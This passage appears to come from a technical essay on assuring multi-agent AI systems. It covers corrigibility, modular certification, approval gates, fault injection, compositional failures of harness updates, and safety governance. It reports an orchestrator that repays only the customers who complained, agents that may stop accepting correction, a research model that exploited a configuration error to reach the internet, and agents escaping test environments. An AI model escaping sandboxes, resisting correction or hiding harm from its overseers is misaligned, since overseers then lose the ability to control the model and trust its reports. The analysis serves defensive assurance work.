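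They describe the additive case as a knife-edge. For example, if acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action now expects 0.55 and no longer waits when the other agent acts. An agent that expects 0.1 would still wait. Small departures from additivity therefore matter only for agents near the limit, so a developer could in principle require a margin.

The theorem does not directly refute Christiano's argument. Christiano wants an agent to switch off because its overseer prefers that. He warns that an agent which accepts correction only as a means to shared goals could stop accepting it after a slight disagreement. Agents in the off-switch game are of this second kind. It is unclear how closely language models resemble either kind. Anderson suggests that training agents to resist exploitation by other agents may tie them more closely to their current goals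 and make them less corrigible.

The example also depends on the agents being able to override the manager. If software removes that option, each agent can only wait or switch off, and waiting together becomes the only equilibrium. In the billing job, the software could do this by blocking any change to a charge unless the manager's approval is on record. The agents could still influence the manager through what they report.

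### What the orchestrator lets a subagent know

A subagent may behave well given what it knows and still help carry out a bad plan, because the orchestrator decides what to tell it. Suppose the billing fault charged 400 customers twice, but only 40 complained. The orchestrator decides to repay only those 40, so it asks the database agent to correct 40 charges and the mail agent to send 40 letters confirming a full refund. Every letter is true, but the other 360 customers never get their money back.

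If a subagent receives exactly the same information from the orchestrator in a harmless situation and a harmful one, it cannot tell them apart. Further ethical training cannot make it refuse only in the harmful situation, because any training that makes it more likely to refuse there also makes it more likely to refuse in the harmless one. In the billing job, the subagents would have received the same requests if only 40 customers had paid twice.

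The orchestrator doesn't have to lie or mean any harm, since it may have searched only the complaints. Attackers can also hide a plan deliberately by dividing it up, as they did in the 2025 espionage campaign. The consultancy transcripts fit this account. Shen and colleagues report that agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned financial projections or web searches contributed without considering the ethics.

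The mail agent could object if its request stated that the 40 letters covered only a tenth of the affected customers. Including that figure wouldn't reveal anyone else's record, so the company could still keep each customer's data separate. But the orchestrator might omit the figure or get it wrong. Ordinary code could instead count the double charges in the database and attach the total to every request, together with the user's original instructions. This works for facts a developer knows to include.

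An objection also has to reach someone who can stop the job. Reporting it only to the orchestrator lets the component that made the plan ignore it. The software could instead pause the job and notify a person, but mistaken objections would then stop harmless jobs. If each of five agents independently objects to 2% of harmless jobs, nearly 10% of them would stop.

Testing the orchestrator's judgement is more informative than testing the subagents', because the orchestrator usually knows more about the plan. A tester could give it the case with 400 affected customers and see whether it repays them all. On very large tasks, even the orchestrator may lack the full picture. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting an overseer look at only small parts of a document that is too long to read, and in their experiments the model that learned to split the questions never saw all of the material. If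 harm is visible only to someone who considers all the parts together, every agent in such a system could be honest and careful and still be unable to notice it.

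## Building and maintaining an assurance case for the whole system

Before a company runs the billing job, it needs more evidence than the good conduct of each agent. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In a modular assurance case, each component has its own argument, which lists the claims it supports, the evidence for them and the claims it depends on from other components. An integration argument then matches each claim that a component depends on with another component that supports it. Contracts follow the same pattern, but an assurance case can use test results and design reviews as evidence alongside proofs. Engineers can give the parts they expect to replace most often their own modules, so that replacing one changes little of the argument.

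### Aircraft functions that share a computer

Aircraft engineers faced this problem when they began to put several functions on one computer. In older aircraft, the autopilot, the flight management system and other functions each had their own computer. The separate hardware kept faults from spreading, and engineers could argue for the safety of each function more or less on its own. Integrated modular avionics replaces these computers with a shared one. It saves hardware and lets functions work together more closely, but it removes the physical barriers between them.

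When Rushby (2001) wrote *Modular Certification*, regulators certified an aeroplane only as a whole. The paper asks whether they could certify the software in parts, and begins with a reason to think they couldn't. Concorde's tyres had two normal interfaces with the rest of the aircraft: they carried its weight on the runway, and they gave off heat inside it after take-off. A contract for those interfaces would cover strength, durability and grip in the wet. But a disintegrating tyre can also pierce the fuel tanks in the wing, and no list of interfaces includes that route. The same tyre might not pose this hazard on another aircraft, so engineers have to examine the tyre and the aircraft together.

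Rushby concludes that modular certification is infeasible in its most general form, and narrows the aim to software functions that share a computer. Even there, engineers first need partitioning, which prevents a failed function from altering another function's memory, stopping its computations or blocking its messages. This protection has to come from outside the functions, because failed software can't be relied on to respect a boundary. In integrated avionics, it comes from the communication system that links the computers, which engineers must also certify for stated kinds and numbers of faults. With partitioning in place, a failed function can affect the others only by supplying bad data or doing its own job badly, and contracts can describe both.

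The contracts also have to cover failure. Verification shows that a system works, while certification must show that it can't go badly wrong even when some of its parts do. The controller for an engine's thrust reverser, for example, may normally use data from the engine controller. It has to check that the data are sound and recent, and do something safe if they are not. Rushby therefore gives each component a normal guarantee, at level 0, and weaker guarantees at higher levels for when something has failed. Faults inside a component get levels of severity in the same way. The rule is:

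*If a component's own faults are at level i, and every component it deals with delivers a guarantee at level i or better, then it delivers a guarantee at level i or better.*

The rule prevents a domino effect, in which each failure makes the next one worse. In the billing job, an overloaded database agent might return a list of double charges clearly marked as partial, which is a level 1 guarantee. If the orchestrator then asks again every few seconds, the extra load could stop the database agent from answering at all, and the orchestrator might guess the charges from the tickets. Under the rule, the orchestrator must answer a level 1 failure with a level 1 response, such as refunding the charges on the list and reporting that others may be missing.

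Rushby adds that no component should let another control its progress. If a sender waits for the receiver to confirm each message, it will wait forever if the receiver has failed. Avionics engineers often prefer a receiver that can cope with missing data. One technique is to set a value to zero after reading it, so that the reader can tell next time whether a new value has arrived. An orchestrator could likewise delete each refund list after using it, so that it doesn't mistake yesterday's list for today's.

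### What agents have in place of partitioning

Rushby's *Compositional Certification* requires that components cannot interact outside the known interfaces, even when some components are faulty or malicious. This is the closed-interface assumption, but the architecture must also enforce it. Agent systems have no single mechanism that enforces it, so developers combine ordinary security controls.

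| What partitioning protects in an aircraft | Counterpart for agents | A gap from the earlier cases |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Each function's memory | Separate conversations, sandboxes and files | Agents in Anthropic's hosted service share one sandbox and one filesystem |
| Each function's computing time | Token budgets, time limits and request quotas | A monitor that checks only between calls lets agents overspend |
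| Messages between functions | Tool gateways and network filters | OpenAI's agents left each other messages in a package store |
| Access to sensors and controls | Credentials and permission checks | Agents with a shared credential could write to that store |

Even perfect versions of these controls would do less for agents than partitioning does for aircraft. Partitioning still lets a fault spread through the data that components exchange. In an aircraft, bad data is often a number, which the receiver can compare with sensible limits. Agents exchange text, which can change what the receiver tries to do, so faults can spread much more easily between them unless the developer restricts a handoff to values such as a charge number and an amount.

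Partitioning is also necessary for failures to be independent, but does not guarantee it, because agents that run the same model can make the same mistakes in separate sandboxes. A company should therefore count a reviewer as an independent safeguard only after measuring how often the reviewer misses the writer's mistakes.

### Model-checking the orchestration code

When the orchestrator is an ordinary script, a model checker can explore everything the script could do. For this check, the developer replaces the language model with a component that may output anything at any time. Rushby describes a similar worst case in avionics, in which a component stays safe without assuming anything about the others, even if they act as though they were malicious.

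A refund step is small enough to follow by hand. The language model proposes a refund, the manager approves or refuses it, and the language model then asks the script to pay. Two amounts, $10 and $100, are enough to expose the faults in three versions of the script:

1. The script sets a flag when the manager approves, and pays any request while the flag is on. The checker finds a violation in three steps: the model proposes $10, the manager approves, and the model requests $100.
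2. The script stores the approved amount and pays only a matching request. The checker finds another violation: after the manager approves $10, the model requests $10 twice and the script pays twice.
3. The script also deletes the approval when it pays. Its memory now holds a pending proposal (none, $10 or $100) and an approval (none, $10 or $100), so it has nine possible states. In all nine, it pays only an amount that has an unused approval, whatever the model requests.

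The third result does not depend on any assumptions about the language model, so it still holds if a hostile ticket misleads the model or the company replaces the model. Ordinary test runs could not establish this, however many the company ran.

The check relies on a complete description of the script. In the nine-state version, the manager approves whatever proposal is pending. On a real screen, the manager might read "$10" and click "approve" just after the model has changed the proposal to $100. The checker can find this fault only if the description includes the screen. The fix is to include in the approval the amount that the manager saw.

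Assuming that the model may output anything also rules out some proofs. Such a model might never request the refund, so the checker cannot prove that customers get their money. The checker also cannot determine whether a letter is true. If a language model does the orchestrating, there is no script to check, but the developer can still check the code between the model and its tools.

### Whole-trace contracts and injected faults

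Paduraru and colleagues propose two kinds of contract for behaviour that nobody can prove in advance. Step contracts apply to a single step, such as one tool call, while trace contracts apply to the run so far and can therefore specify the order of steps. One of their templates requires a verification step no more than h steps before any action with outside effects.

The template is too weak for the billing company to use as it is. With h = 5, a trace would satisfy it even if the judge checked only the first letter and the mail agent then sent three. The template doesn't require the judge to have checked the letter being sent, or to have approved it. A better contract would require a verdict of "pass" for the exact text that the mail agent sends.

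Paduraru and colleagues then look for small disturbances that break a contract. A tester can change the wording of a request, delay or corrupt a response from a service, shuffle retrieved documents, or add notes to the agents' memory. Each disturbance has a cost:

cost = c₁ × (changed tokens) + c₂ × (triggered faults) + c₃ × (size of the change to a response)

The tester sets a limit on the total weight of the disturbances and searches for the lowest-weight combination that causes a violation. If a 30-second delay in the database is enough to make the orchestrator reuse an old refund list, the company should expect that to happen in ordinary use. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, since it may have missed a low-weight disturbance, and the result depends on the weights the tester chose.

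They also inject faults to see whether the system contains them. The system must detect a fault within w steps and respond within w′ steps of detecting it. It can respond by retrying, using another service, changing the plan or calling a person. The final output must also meet its contracts.

This condition allows the harm to happen before anyone detects the fault. Suppose w and w′ are both 3 and the database returns an outdated address at step 10. The mail agent sends the letter at step 11, the system detects the old date at step 12, and it calls a person at step 13. The timing is within the limits, but the letter has already been sent. A separate privacy contract would mark the run as a failure, which is useful in testing but comes too late to prevent the harm in real use. The software has to confirm that its data are current before it takes an action that nobody can undo.

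A mediator between the agents and their tools can allow an action, block it or rewrite it. Turning a payment into a request for approval is a safe rewrite, but lowering the payment to a permitted maximum is riskier. If the mediator cuts a refund from $100 to $50 and nobody tells the mail agent, it will still write to the customer promising $100.

When a test finds a violation, the framework stores the random seed, the injected faults and the tools' responses so developers can repeat the run after each change to the system. These recordings can go out of date, because a new model may send the database a query that the recording doesn't include. Paduraru and colleagues report no empirical study, so nobody knows yet how many real faults the framework would find or what resources the search would need.

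### A short assurance case for the billing job

The case below is for a version of the billing job that includes several of the repairs from earlier examples:

- Ordinary code builds one packet per customer from the database. Each packet holds that customer's record and address on file.
- A new mail-agent session writes a note for each packet and receives nothing else. A mail gateway sends the note and the record to the packet's address, once.
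- A charge gateway changes a charge only if there is an unused approval for that charge and amount.
- The coding agent works with invented records, and a person decides when its patch goes live.
- Each agent has its own sandbox and can reach only the tools on its list.
- A timer outside the agents stops the whole run after 24 hours.

The case also has to define what counts as leaving the company. If the agents run on a model provider's servers, every prompt that contains a customer's record sends that record to the provider. The privacy claim is then false as written, unless the company treats the provider as part of its own operations or runs the models itself. The case assumes the company does one of these.

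| System property | What local evidence settles | What enforced conditions on the joins settle | What only tests of the whole can support |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No customer record leaves the company except to that customer | The packet code selects one customer's record and address. The mail gateway sends only to that address. | Each mail session sees one packet. No agent has another permitted way to send data out. | There is no way out that the developer overlooked. Letters reach the right people. |
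| No charge changes without human approval | The charge gateway uses each approval once, for the named charge and amount. | No other part of the job can change a charge. Only the manager's login can create an approval. | The manager notices wrong refunds before approving them. |
| The task ends | The timer goes off after 24 hours. | No agent can reset the timer, and it stops every subagent. | Most runs finish the work, and a run that stops early leaves nothing half done. |

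For privacy, the first two columns combine by the basic rule for contracts. The packet contains one customer's record, the session that writes the note has received no other record, and the gateway sends the result to that customer's address. A letter to customer 7 therefore cannot contain customer 8's record. This holds even if the model behind the mail agent is error-prone or hostile, because none of the claims in these two columns depends on a language model behaving well.

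The third column needs a different kind of evidence. A tester can look for overlooked ways for customer data to leave the company by adapting the unique-string test for isolation. The tester puts the string in an invented customer's record, then searches for it in everything that leaves the company except that customer's letter. Wrong addresses are harder to test with invented customers because the errors are in real customers' records, such as an old inbox that a former partner still reads. The company could telephone a sample of real customers to check their addresses before writing to them.

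To test the approval step, somebody could add ten wrong refunds to the manager's queue. If the manager approves three of them, the property still holds because a human approved each one, but it protects customers less than the company intended. To test the last property, a tester can stop the run after each step. If the run stops between a refund and its letter, the next run should send the letter without paying the refund again.

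As with the mail agent alone, tests like these give rates and not certainties, and only for the mix of tickets in the tests.

All three properties can hold while the company treats its customers badly. In the earlier example, the fault had charged 400 customers twice, and the orchestrator repaid only the 40 who complained. Yet no record leaked, the manager approved every refund, and the task ended. Writing the assurance case doesn't by itself reveal this failure, because the case covers only the properties listed in it. The company could add a fourth property, that every double charge is either refunded or reported to the manager as unresolved. Ordinary code can check this at the end of a run by adding the refunded and reported charges and comparing the sum with the number of double charges in the database.

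### Replacing a part

If a new component refines the old one's contract, meaning it assumes no more and guarantees no less, the company doesn't need to check the whole system again. In the billing case, the privacy argument allows the mail agent to write anything, so any replacement model fits it. But the company has to collect new evidence wherever the old evidence depended on how a particular model behaves.

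| Change | Arguments that still hold | Evidence to collect again |
| :- | :- | :- |
| New model for the mail agent | All the claims in the first two columns | Accuracy and tone of the notes, and how often the reviewer misses the new model's mistakes |
| New model for the orchestrator | All the claims in the first two columns | Full runs that test for dropped context and unfinished work |
| New packet format | The approval and timer claims | Tests of the packet code and the mail gateway, and whether the mail agent can read the new format |
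| Network access for the coding agent | The two gateways and the timer | The search for ways out, and the check for dangerous combinations of capabilities |

Any co-failure certificate that includes the replaced agent also expires.

After the last change in the table, the coding agent can do things it could not do before, so it guarantees less, and the new version does not refine the old one. A local check can miss this because the agent may pass all its tests without ever using the network.

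### Updates that pass alone and fail together

Many agents now change even when their models stay the same. The software around a model, called its harness, supplies the model's memory, prompts, tools and skills (reusable instructions for a kind of task). Some harnesses rewrite these parts automatically after each task. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two updates that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

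In one of their illustrations, members of an authorised group may use the bank accounts the agent knows about. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Neither update alone lets Bob use an account, but the two together do.

The experiment kept the model fixed (Qwen3-32B, an open model) and generated updates with published methods for improving agents. None of the updates came from an attacker. For each pair of updates, the researchers ran the same request with neither update, with each update alone, and with both. They kept a case only if the agent acted safely with the original harness and, with each update alone, acted safely and still completed the task. A case counted as a compositional failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates.

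| Benchmark | Cases run | Cases kept | Failures with both updates | Failure rate |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

Testing every pair would not have been enough either. Zhang and colleagues also tested groups of three updates, keeping a group only if all seven smaller configurations (no updates, each update alone, and each pair) were safe. All three updates together still failed in 15 of 138 cases on AgentDojo and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench.

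The rates provide little evidence of how often such failures happen in practice, and the paper does not present them as an estimate of that. The 600 AgentDojo cases are all variants of one request, to calculate a refund, and all include the same new tool. They come from ten pairs of updates, so the 22 failures are not independent findings. Some failures may also be due to chance. If every configuration had the same 14% chance of breaking a rule, about 14% of the kept cases would fail in the joint run even if the updates never interacted. The researchers examined the agents' tool calls and their effects for evidence of an interaction, but they do not report repeating each configuration, which would have shown how much the results vary by chance.

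These failures are consistent with the theory of refinement, because an update that adds a tool lets the agent do more, just as network access does for the coding agent. On Agent Security Bench, each agent gained one powerful tool, such as a credential manager, that its tasks did not require. The agents did not use the tool in the first tests, and the researchers correctly recorded those runs as safe, but this is a much weaker result than showing that the agents could not use it.

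The parts of a harness are also unusually hard to separate. The effect of a memory entry depends on a model that reads it together with the prompt and the list of tools. Because these parts aren't partitioned, a contract for a memory entry alone would guarantee little. The study covers a single agent's harness and doesn't test subagents. Subagents with separate conversations are at least easier to isolate from one another than the parts of one prompt.

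The number of combinations to test grows quickly. With ten versions each of a memory, a prompt and a tool, there are 3 × 10² + 10³ = 1,300 combinations of two or three parts, and one more version of any part adds 120.

Zhang and colleagues therefore built a monitor that checks combinations only when they occur. It keeps a list of groups of harness parts that might interact, some from past runs and some that a smaller language model rates as plausible. When every part in a group has contributed to the same decision, the monitor checks the agent's next action before it takes effect.

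| Method | Failures left, out of 43 | Added time per task |
| :- | :- | :- |
| No defence | 43 | none |
| Retest the whole harness after each update | 12 | 77 to 138 seconds |
| Check every action | 1 | 81 to 140 seconds |
| Check only when a listed group is active | 3 | 20 to 33 seconds |

Retesting the whole harness missed 12 failures, which is a reason for caution about the last column of the billing case. A test run can detect a bad combination only if its members happen to come together during the run. The monitor can detect one only when that happens in real use, and it checked only 20% to 34% of actions.

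The checker applied the benchmarks' own safety criteria. A company would not have these and would need a coded rule or a judge that can make mistakes. The paper also gives no success rate for agents without any defence, so it is unclear whether the monitor stopped some harmless work.

In the billing job, the gateways would limit the damage from a bad combination of updates, because the charge gateway still requires an approval no matter what the updates lead the database agent to request. But an update that can change the gateways themselves, or the list of tools an agent may reach, changes the joins, so the company has to repeat the integration argument before accepting the update.

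### What developers and governments ask for

OpenAI is working towards structured safety arguments for training frontier models, but these would not cover the systems that customers build from those models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case like those in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" for now because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. OpenAI is still working on a framework to codify these practices, and its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation.

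In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described layers of protection for three stages: research, use by staff and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI directs teams of its own models to try to break out of the research environment. A control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Output also stops if the control system becomes unavailable, which is the kind of guarantee for abnormal cases that Rushby asks for.

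OpenAI does not claim that its sandboxes are impossible to breach. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days. EconoTimes also reports that once a model has passed review, staff can use it with access to the internet and company systems. Evidence that a model stayed inside the research environment cannot support claims about that later stage, where the connections between components are different.

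The law mostly focuses on assessing the model. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's rules for frontier models and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A company that builds the billing job on such a model can use the developer's assessment as evidence about one component, but still has to make its own assurance argument for the gateways, permissions and handoffs. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their test environments, and the state is asking the court to make the company adopt safeguards.

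The Australian government has commissioned guidance on whole systems of agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort such systems by who can set the rules:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules.
- **Open environments:** agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

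They advise an organisation to identify which of these applies to its system, choose matching controls, decide whether to deploy at all, and keep overseeing it afterwards. This advice is not compulsory. The report makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to any action.

The billing job falls under singular governance as long as the company runs every agent itself. The assurance case above depends on this, because it assumes that the company can inspect each sandbox, restrict each credential and stop each subagent. If a vendor runs the mail agent on its own servers, the company can still control what goes into a packet, but it can no longer check for itself that each session starts empty or that the vendor's agent has no other way to send data out. Those claims would rest on the vendor's evidence and the agreement between the two companies. According to Reid and colleagues,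 such arrangements need several things that researchers and standards bodies have yet to supply, including methods for evaluating several agents together and standards for identifying agents.
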